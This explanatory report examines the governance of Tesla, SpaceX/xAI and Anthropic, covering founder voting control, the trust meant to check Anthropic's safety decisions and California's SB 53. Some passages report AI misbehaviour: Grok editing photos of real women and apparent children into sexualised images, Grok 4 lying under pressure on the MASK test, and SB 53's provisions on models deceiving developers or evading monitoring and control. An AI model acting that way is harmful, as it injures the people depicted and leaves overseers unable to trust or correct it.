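Tesla is installing a production line in Fremont, California, that is meant to make a million robots a year. It plans to start a second in Texas in 2027, with an eventual capacity of 10 million. Hyundai, by comparison, plans for 30,000 a year by 2028. But Tesla does not say how many robots it has built or delivered, and customers could not yet order one, according to *Tesla Aktie: Optimus beim Humanoiden-Gipfel* (2026). Musk replied "No" when the organiser of a robotics conference said that reservations might open in December.

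At the annual meeting on December 3, 2026, Musk guessed that Optimus might eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that he also said mass-producing the robot is much harder than building prototypes. The hand is especially difficult because it must survive heavy use but be soft enough to pick up delicate objects. Some necessary chips and parts are not yet available in large numbers.

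Some roboticists think the human shape is a mistake. RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian and chairs a company that makes factory robots, told CNN that legs are unnecessary in a factory, where wheels are far more efficient (HotNews.ro's *Armata de roboți a lui Elon Musk* (2026)). Scaringe has a competing product to sell, but most of the robots in Amazon's warehouses have wheels, which supports his point.

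In December 2025 an Optimus robot fell backwards at a demonstration in Miami. Its hand movements as it fell made some viewers suspect that a person was controlling it remotely. A heavy robot that loses its balance can also injure anyone standing next to it.

Tesla did not sign the 2022 pledge against arming general-purpose robots, and it is not one of the twelve companies whose frontier safety frameworks METR compared. As long as Optimus works in Tesla's own factories, workplace-safety law is the main outside check on it. Product-safety law will matter more once Tesla sells the robot to families.

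### The vote on investing in xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a private company. It makes the chatbot Grok, and in March 2025 it bought the social network X, formerly Twitter. At Tesla's meeting in November 2025, a shareholder proposed that the board authorise an investment in xAI. The board made no recommendation. Glass Lewis advised voting against, because it did not think shareholders should decide such a matter.

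Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) gives the count:

| | Votes (million) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| For | 1,060 | 43% |
| Against | 916 | 37% |
| Abstained | 473 | 19% |

Excluding abstentions, about 54% of votes were in favour of the investment. But Tesla's bylaws count an abstention as a vote against, so the proposal failed. More than twice as many shares abstained as on any other proposal that day. If Musk voted his roughly 500 million shares in favour, the other shareholders opposed the investment by about 916 million shares to 560 million.

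The vote was advisory, and Tesla said the board would take it into consideration (Electrek, 2025). In January 2026 Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI, according to TBPN Digest (2026). The board had the right to invest without asking shareholders, but it had let them vote, and it bought into the chief executive's own company after they declined to approve the investment. The sum was small for Tesla and less than 1% of the valuation soon reported for xAI.

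### SpaceX buys xAI and lists its shares

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, valuing it at $250 billion (UA.News' *The Tesla-SpaceX Merger* (2026)), a fifth of the combined company's $1.25 trillion valuation. Tesla's stake in xAI presumably became a small stake in SpaceX. SpaceX went public on June 11, selling shares at $135 each and raising $75 billion, the most any company had ever raised in a listing. Its investors own a frontier AI lab along with the rocket and Starlink satellite businesses, but they have unusually little say over them.

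Musk controls SpaceX through its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He holds 93.6% of them and 12.3% of the Class A shares, which carry one vote each (investingLive, 2026). *SpaceX IPO Governance* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that only a shareholder vote can remove him as chief executive, chief technology officer or chairman, so nobody can remove him unless he agrees, and the arrangement has no end date.

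Those votes also make SpaceX a controlled company. According to Fortune (2026), it therefore does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. In October 2026 it listed six independent directors, one of whom chaired a single committee that handled pay and nominations. Musk could drop that arrangement without breaking the exchange's rules.

SpaceX's bylaws send most disputes with shareholders to private arbitration and bar class actions and jury trials. The SEC used to discourage such terms but said in September 2025 that they did not conflict with federal securities law. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes SpaceX as the first large company to adopt them when it went public. The ban on class actions particularly affects small investors, because someone who loses $2,000 because of a misleading statement will rarely pay for a lawyer without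 being able to share the cost with thousands of others who have the same complaint.

Texas law lets a listed company require a shareholder to own a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its stock, before bringing a derivative suit, and SpaceX set its minimum at 3%. The Texas Business Court hears the suits that are still allowed. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* notes that controlled companies are more likely to face derivative suits than any other kind. Tesla has a similar rule, which its investors declined to repeal in November 2025.

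| Company and date | Market value | Cost of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, valuation before listing | $1.25 trillion | $37.5 billion |
| SpaceX, at the listing price, June 2026 | $1.77 trillion | $53 billion |
| SpaceX, December 4, 2026 | About $1.78 trillion | $53 billion |
| Tesla, December 4, 2026 | $1.62 trillion | $49 billion |

The December figure for SpaceX is the two companies' combined value of about $3.4 trillion minus Tesla's. In October 2025, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street were the only outside investors that owned more than 3% of Tesla. All three manage large index funds and rarely sue the companies they invest in. The two pension funds that won a new board committee from Alphabet would have been far too small to bring the same case against SpaceX.

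A plaintiff who owned enough shares would still struggle to win. Texas law protects directors and officers from liability unless they commit fraud or intentional misconduct, exceed the company's legal powers or knowingly break the law. A board that never asked about AI risk might not be liable under that standard, although oversight claims are hard to win in Delaware too. SpaceX has also adopted Texas's limits on shareholder proposals, which require a sponsor to own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes. The usual federal rule requires only $2,000 of stock held for three years.

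Investors knew about these terms before they bought. In May, pension officials from New York State, New York City and California objected to six features of SpaceX's governance, including the arbitration rule and Musk's three jobs (The Texas Lawbook). In June, the Council of Institutional Investors wrote to the company defending the principle of one share, one vote (CII, 2026). SpaceX kept the terms, and its shares rose 19% on the first day of trading.

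### xAI's safety framework and the Grok images

xAI published a draft of its Risk Management Framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline in May for the final version, and published that version in August. It covers help with weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control over a model. Unlike Google and Meta, xAI based some of its release criteria on simple numerical limits. A model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. It should also lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

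Outsiders can check numbers more easily than a judgement about "severe harm", but the limit on lying is very loose. Grok 4 passed despite lying in 43% of cases, according to its model card. xAI published the card in August 2025, about six weeks after releasing the model.

The worst failure so far, which was unrelated to these limits, came in late December 2025, when users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people, mostly women and some of them children, to show them in bikinis or underwear, or wearing even less. Users needed no technical skill, because they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok for the edit. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

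On January 9, 2026, X changed Grok so that only paying subscribers could edit images in replies. A spokesman for the British prime minister objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for paying users.

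Meanwhile, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, followed by California's attorney general on January 14 and the European Commission on January 26. The broader restriction came only after the first blocks and investigations, which suggests that government pressure had more effect than any internal review.

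xAI could have prevented much of the harm with an ordinary check before launch. Its testers did not need to estimate the chances of a catastrophe. They needed to upload a photograph of a clothed person and ask Grok to undress her. Meta's rules for chatbots that talked to children are a similar case, in that the dangerous behaviour was obvious to anyone who looked and lay outside the company's framework for catastrophic risks.

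SpaceX bought xAI within weeks of the scandal, so any fines or damages now fall on SpaceX and its shareholders. Shareholders who conclude that the company misled them about Grok's safety will usually have to bring individual claims in private arbitration, whereas most investors in other listed AI developers could join a class action in open court.

### Deals between Musk's companies

Tesla sold more than half a billion dollars' worth of products to Musk's other companies in 2025, including about $430.1 million to xAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). SpaceX bought about $131 million of Tesla's Cybertrucks, as much as 6% of that model's sales. Musk was on both sides of these deals, and SpaceX's purchases raised sales of a truck that was selling badly. The deals may still have been fair, since SpaceX needs vehicles and xAI needs equipment for its data centres.

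Musk owns a larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put his share of SpaceX's equity at about 42% in April 2026, and he owned almost 16% of Tesla in late 2025. A dollar of value that moves from Tesla to SpaceX therefore costs him about 16 cents and earns him about 42 cents. This gives him a reason to let Tesla sell to SpaceX too cheaply, or to give SpaceX the better engineers.

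The companies also compete for scarce resources. They are jointly developing a chip plant called Terafab, which is meant to supply Tesla's cars and robots as well as SpaceX's data centres (Mint's *Why Elon Musk is weighing a Tesla-SpaceX merger*). Musk hopes for volume production by late 2028. If the plant makes too few chips, someone will have to decide whether to supply Optimus or Grok first.

Neither company has restricted Musk's other activities. Tesla disclosed that he would not accept a pay award with conditions that did so. In its charter, SpaceX gives up its claim to certain business opportunities that come to Musk, so he can take them elsewhere. SpaceX also gives him incentives that compete with Tesla's. In January 2026 its board granted him a billion shares that depend on SpaceX's market value and on a Mars colony of a million people. A further 300 million shares depend on its market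 value and on very large data centres in space.

In June 2024, Tesla shareholders including a Cleveland pension fund brought a derivative suit in Delaware, accusing Musk of founding xAI as a competitor to Tesla and diverting staff and Nvidia chips to it. Critics such as Electrek make the same complaint. Musk's defenders can reply that Tesla uses Grok in its cars and that xAI is a good customer. The shareholders sued before Tesla adopted its ownership threshold for derivative suits, and a new plaintiff with a stake the size of theirs would not get as far.

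### The proposed merger

A merger would end many of these conflicts, but someone would first have to set a price. On a call on October 20, 2026, Musk revealed that each company had formed a special committee of independent directors to study the idea, and said he saw "a lot of merit" in it (CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge* (2026)). The next morning Tesla's shares rose 3.8% and SpaceX's 9.9%. SpaceX had also reported a 161% rise in revenue on the call, so its larger gain does not show that investors expected it to get the better deal.

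Musk cannot join the committees' discussions and has compared the process to an "odd kabuki dance". International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger* (2026) reports that the committees may also consider licences, joint ventures or supply agreements. Denholm leads Tesla's committee. Ira Ehrenpreis sits on both companies' boards and chairs SpaceX's committee on pay and nominations. The press has not named him as a member of Tesla's committee.

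By December 4 the committees had not agreed on terms. At Tesla's annual meeting the day before, Denholm made a short statement and took no questions on the subject. She was re-elected with 75.6% of the votes cast for or against, and Musk with 95.6%, according to Tesla Mag's *95,6 % pour Elon Musk, 75,6 % pour Robyn Denholm* (2026). ISS and Glass Lewis had recommended voting against her. The ballot had no shareholder proposals, down from eight in 2025.

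Tesla's shareholders would have the main outside check on a merger, since Musk can carry a vote at SpaceX alone. More than half of all Tesla shares would have to be in favour (EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026)), so a share that does not vote has the same effect as a vote against. Tesla had 3,953 million shares, and about 2,909 million voted in the December election of directors. At that turnout, as *Tesla Aktie: Generalprobe für die SpaceX-Fusion* (2026) calculates, a merger would need:

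1,976 / 2,909 ≈ 68%

Brokers held another 379 million shares without voting instructions from the owners. In September the SEC cleared a Tesla programme that automatically votes participating small investors' shares as the board recommends (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*). If the programme covered all 379 million, only about 55% of the other votes would need to be in favour. It will probably cover far fewer, but even a modest number could decide a close vote, and these investors would have given their instructions before they knew the price.

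Tesla's shareholders would also be voting on their own future influence. Suppose SpaceX paid them in one-vote shares at the market values of early December. The percentages in SpaceX's filing imply that of every 100 existing SpaceX shares, about 54 carry one vote and 46 carry ten. That makes 514 votes, of which Musk has about 437. The merger would add about 91 new one-vote shares, and Musk would receive about 15 of them for his Tesla stake:

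(437 + 15) / (514 + 91) ≈ 75%

Tesla's investors can now outvote Musk, but they would become investors in a company where he has about three quarters of the votes. That is far more than the 25% he wanted before building his robots, and he would not have to deliver any robots to get it.

A merger with SpaceX could also affect Musk's pay. If another company takes control of Tesla, the operating targets in his 2025 award no longer apply, and the payout depends only on Tesla's market value, taking the deal price into account. If the merger counted as such a takeover, Musk would earn nothing from the award at a price that valued Tesla just below $2 trillion, but 35 million shares at a slightly higher price. Tesla's committee would have to consider whether to change those terms as well as whether the price was fair.

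### Whether founder control pays off

The best argument for Musk's control is that his projects take a long time. SpaceX spent years developing reusable rockets, and shareholders worried about the next quarter might have stopped the work. Sonnenfeld and Tian point to Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and to Alphabet's founders, who used similar voting power to back investments that took a decade to pay off. They also dispute the common warning that a founder who sells shares but keeps the votes will waste other people's money.

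Some cases are poor evidence that founders need extra votes to protect long-term projects from impatient shareholders. SpaceX developed its rockets as a private company, so its success is weak evidence of how a listed company should divide votes. Tesla went public in 2010 with one vote per share, and its investors have tolerated long and risky projects. Alphabet's founders had enough votes to protect Boston Dynamics from shareholders, but their own managers decided that ten years was too long to wait.

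Studies of larger groups of companies mostly suggest that founder control becomes more costly with time. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that the value of American dual-class companies rose with insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared companies that had permanent dual-class structures with those whose structures would expire. The two groups had similar valuations soon after listing, but seven or more years later the permanent group traded at a substantial discount.

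These results are averages, and founders who choose permanent control may differ from other founders in other ways. By contrast, the 2024 study found higher returns at companies with several share classes, though this may partly reflect the success of a few very large technology companies. An investor who believes that Musk is exceptional can reasonably discount the averages. Doing so is harder to justify for a structure with no end date, because his judgement may decline.

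An expiry date on Musk's extra votes at SpaceX would preserve much of their benefit, because he would still have years to develop rockets and AI models without fear of dismissal. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel proposed expiry dates for such votes in 2017, and The National Law Review gives the recommended range as seven to fifteen years after listing. Under that range, Musk's extra votes would lapse between 2033 and 2041 unless the other shareholders renewed them.

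## Anthropic: a listed company with a public benefit purpose and a trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees. It went public on November 19, 2026, five months after SpaceX. Its founders kept a majority of the votes, as Musk did at SpaceX. Musk chooses most of SpaceX's directors, but at Anthropic a trust whose members own no stock elects four of the seven. Anthropic's charter also commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's, and a private sale of shares raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion, so a safety decision that worries investors could cost them a great deal.

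### What the directors must balance

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may protect the public if shareholders benefit too. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's board could therefore delay a model and openly admit that shareholders would never recover the cost, an admission that would put directors of an ordinary company at legal risk.

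Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. At a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An institution could easily meet that threshold, which is far below the $53 billion stake that SpaceX requires for a derivative suit. But a hospital that criminals used Claude to attack could not bring such a suit unless it owned stock in the company.

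Such a suit would be much harder to win than to file. The directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that someone of sound judgement could approve. Under the statute, owning stock does not by itself create a conflict, so a founder on the board with $20 billion of shares can count as disinterested. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong does not breach the duty of loyalty, and so generally owes no damages.

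Directors who had read their testers' report would probably win a lawsuit over their decision, whether they released the model or waited, as they would under the business judgment rule at an ordinary company. The legal form therefore allows caution but does not require it. It mainly requires the company to report to shareholders, at least every two years, on how it has pursued its purpose.

### Five classes of stock

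Since the law leaves so much to the directors, it matters who elects them. Anthropic divides that power among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
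| F | One share, held by a company the founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' extra votes are new, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Issuing more stock cannot dilute them, because the Class F share adjusts to carry 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares exist. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that any four of the seven founders decide how to vote it. If no four agree, its votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. Unlike Musk and Zuckerberg, chief executive Dario Amodei therefore cannot win a vote alone and needs the support of three other founders.

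The founders own far less of the company than they control. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.70 billion Class A shares, including some stock options. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies some 16.9 billion in all. The founders' stake is then:

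1.70 / 16.9 ≈ 10%

They can vote those shares too, which brings them to at least 55% of the votes on general matters. The true figure is higher, because Class N shares do not vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave them with about 2% of the company, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes.

This control has no set end date, but it can end. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace it all at once (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

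### What the trust can do

Anthropic designed the trust partly to avoid the problems of OpenAI, where a non-profit board with no duty to maximise returns controlled the company. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft and from employees who held valuable equity. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried customers and investors that this could not happen at Anthropic.

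His main reason still holds. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It can only advise the company and choose directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was planning the trust, thought a crisis like OpenAI's was still possible at Anthropic.

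Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors in consultation with the company (CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*). In late October 2026, one of the five seats was empty. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October.

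Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four trustees is known mainly for it. An earlier trustee, Paul Christiano, was a leading safety researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This weakness is serious because trustees who cannot judge a technical warning may not notice when directors neglect one. The trustees can still choose directors with the right knowledge, but the board's safety and risk committee has only two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Alphabet has no board committee with safety in its title, so Anthropic is at least clearer about which directors should ask about safety.

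The trust has had a majority on the board only since April 14, 2026, when Narasimhan joined, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that handles nominations, which gives an executive a say in who joins the board that supervises her.

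### Who could insist on a delay

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could earn several billion dollars in two months, and its testers want to delay the release by two months to run more tests. The managers would normally decide. If Dario Amodei agrees with the testers, he can order the delay, and only the board can overrule him. If he wants to release the model, the testers need the support of four directors.

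| Who wants the delay | What they can do | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Postpone the release | Four of the seven directors |
| Four directors | Instruct the chief executive, or replace him | The trust, by replacing directors it elected |
| The trust | Advise, and replace its directors until four support the delay | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, by dissolving the trust |
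| Founders, as shareholders | Elect three directors | The four directors whom the trust elects |
| Outside shareholders | Sell, sue or make a proposal | The founders, in any general vote |

The four directors whom the trust elects owe their duties to the company and do not take orders from the trust. They might decide for themselves that the model is safe enough. The trust's only formal response would be to remove and replace one or more of them, a drastic step over a two-month delay. It would more likely try persuasion first, and the directors would know that it could remove them.

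Suppose the four directors hold firm and all the founders want to release. The founders' 50.1% does not help them, because the Class F share has no vote on those four seats. They would have to dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this requires approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights.

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, sees this as the weak point. He told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and cancel the trust's control. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way. Employees have a strong motive to join such an alliance because the 5,300 of them hold an estimated $232 billion of equity. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. At OpenAI in 2023, staff with equity helped reverse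 the board's decision. Tallarita also expects safe but unprofitable decisions to lower the share price, which would lead shareholders to press the company.

The alliance would be harder to form than his objection suggests. Any one founder can block it by refusing, so the trust survives as long as it has a single ally among the seven. The vote would also take time, because a listed company has to notify its shareholders and call a meeting, and a two-month delay might be nearly over by then. The second vote could be an obstacle too. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected when Anthropic filed, the employees' shares would be about 15% of the company, so the employees and founders together would own at most a quarter. Their share of the votes would be larger, since Class N shares carry no votes, and the employees' special Class E shares may count as well. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really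 control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E shares as carrying votes on specified protections.

But the founders may not need to dissolve the trust, because if all seven told the directors they were ready to do so, the directors might give way to save it. The power to dissolve the trust is therefore most dangerous when the founders are united, as they have been so far. Anthropic can reply that a trust nobody could remove would also be dangerous, since its members choose one another and might one day make poor decisions. According to Fortune (2026), an earlier arrangement gave a similar power to a supermajority of the investors. Requiring every founder to agree protects the trust better from impatient investors, but not from the founders themselves. Anthropic's structure is still better than OpenAI's, according to a paper covered in the same June article.

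### What the company tells investors

A draft of Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of Class A stock (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. The inclusion of long-term interests is important because an ordinary company defends its safety spending by saying that it will pay off eventually.

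These warnings also protect Anthropic in court, because an investor who bought the stock after reading them could hardly claim that the company had hidden the risk of a delayed model. The warnings do not commit Anthropic to delay anything. In the same document, Anthropic warns that its safeguards may prove inadequate and that it may fail to recognise which abilities need restricting.

Dario Amodei went further on the day of the listing. He promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control, and that it would "not bend" to business or political pressure. This is a strong promise for a chief executive to make to new shareholders, but it has no test or deadline, and Anthropic decides when it is confident. A court would probably find the promise too general to support a claim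 that investors were misled.

Mowshowitz finds a different emphasis in the prospectus. In his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will not slow frontier AI development on its own, because it thinks the rest of such a plan works only if the whole industry takes part. He also thinks Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In his view, the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The two accounts are compatible if Amodei was promising only to hold back any particular model that seems unsafe, rather than to slow Anthropic's progress in general.

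Anthropic could afford a short delay. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so it could lose a quarter's sales and still have most of its cash. A long delay would be harder to afford because, by his count, Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet those commitments only if its sales keep growing fast, which probably depends on releasing better models.

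### The pause commitment

From 2023, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause training if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

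Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace, and would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Amodei wrote in a September essay that not building the technology could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. He wrote that Anthropic sought a middle way by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially and by getting companies to compete on safety.

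The argument is partly persuasive, since one company's pause would not stop the others. But Anthropic's competitors were already racing when it made the original promise. A commitment to pause also matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic had far more to lose in early 2026 than in 2023. Outsiders cannot rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw at that point. The trust did not prevent the change, although the directors it had appointed were not yet a majority of the board.

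Anthropic has since held back a product. In April it restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected partners because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the general public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, credits the delay to agreement between the trust and the founders, but notes that they believed at the time that they were "leading the pack". The delay therefore doesn't show whether they would hold back a model if they believed they were behind.

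Anthropic's record with the American military is mixed. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk after talks broke down in February. Few companies of its size have risked losing a major customer over such terms. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, asks how the refusal fits with Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a defence contractor whose software the military uses for targeting.

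### METR's review

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, the evaluator that first proposed frontier safety frameworks, examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training.

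METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Anthropic deserves credit for exposing itself to this criticism. Most reviews at Google and Microsoft stay inside the company, and an outsider could not have made the point about monitoring from published documents alone.

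The finding about capabilities matters most for a decision to delay, because it may not hold for long. According to NPR, METR concluded in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI in research. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, Anthropic will need much better evidence about its safeguards before it releases much stronger models, and gathering that evidence might delay a release.

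### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cite the February decision on pauses. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

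If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the charge of racing is well supported, because the company depends on achieving what it warns about. The signatures are weaker evidence about how safe Anthropic is compared with other developers. Signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and they would presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

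Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary came the next day and is the company's clearest public answer to this kind of criticism. He said at the same event that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. Anthropic's defenders can point to the restrictions on Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and METR's access as burdens it accepted. Its critics may answer that a company can be unsafe without being reckless if nobody yet knows how to control what it is building. Amodei does not dispute the danger, but he disagrees with them about whether a careful company reduces it by staying at the frontier.

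## Laws that make published safety commitments binding

Anthropic broke no law when it dropped its commitment to pause training in February 2026. If it had left the commitment in place and then violated it, California could have sued it for a penalty. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, but leaves most of the content to them. The European Union prescribes more of the content and can impose much larger fines. Injuries caused by robots mostly fall under older, separate rules for machines.

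### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn far more than that, and xAI can count as large through its parent, SpaceX. Companies rarely publish how much computing a model took, so outsiders cannot always tell which models qualify.

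A large developer's framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall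 in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and any part outsiders played in them. This duty applies as soon as outsiders can use the model, even if the company calls it a preview, unless those outsiders are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card, and a company that did the same now would break the law.

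### From a broken promise to a fine

Suppose a listed company promises in its framework that before releasing any model that crosses its cyberattack threshold, it will have an outside team test the model's safeguards. A new model crosses the threshold, and the outside team needs four more weeks to finish testing. A competitor has just launched a similar product, so the executive in charge releases the model without waiting. The company states in its published report that it followed its framework.

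An engineer tells California's attorney general that their company skipped a test its published safety framework required before releasing a model. The attorney general, who alone can sue for the penalty, investigates and files a civil suit. The suit must prove that the framework required the test and that the company skipped it, but not that the model harmed anyone. A false statement in the company's report could be a second violation. The company could defend the statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith, but SB 53 provides no such defence for breaking the framework.

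Each violation can cost up to $1 million, so the company might pay $2 million. If the model earns $1 billion a month, that is about an hour and a half of sales, whereas waiting four weeks would have cost more than $900 million. The fine alone is unlikely to deter anyone. A court's finding that the company had misled the public could be much more expensive, because investors, customers and other regulators could use it against the company.

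The company could also have launched on time legally by amending its framework the day before to allow outside testing after the release, and publishing the amendment and its reasons a few weeks later.

### Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public does not see these reports, but from January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that names no company.

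An incident is critical if someone gains access to a model's weights and this leads to injury or death, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a developer loses control of a model and it hurts someone. It is also critical if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

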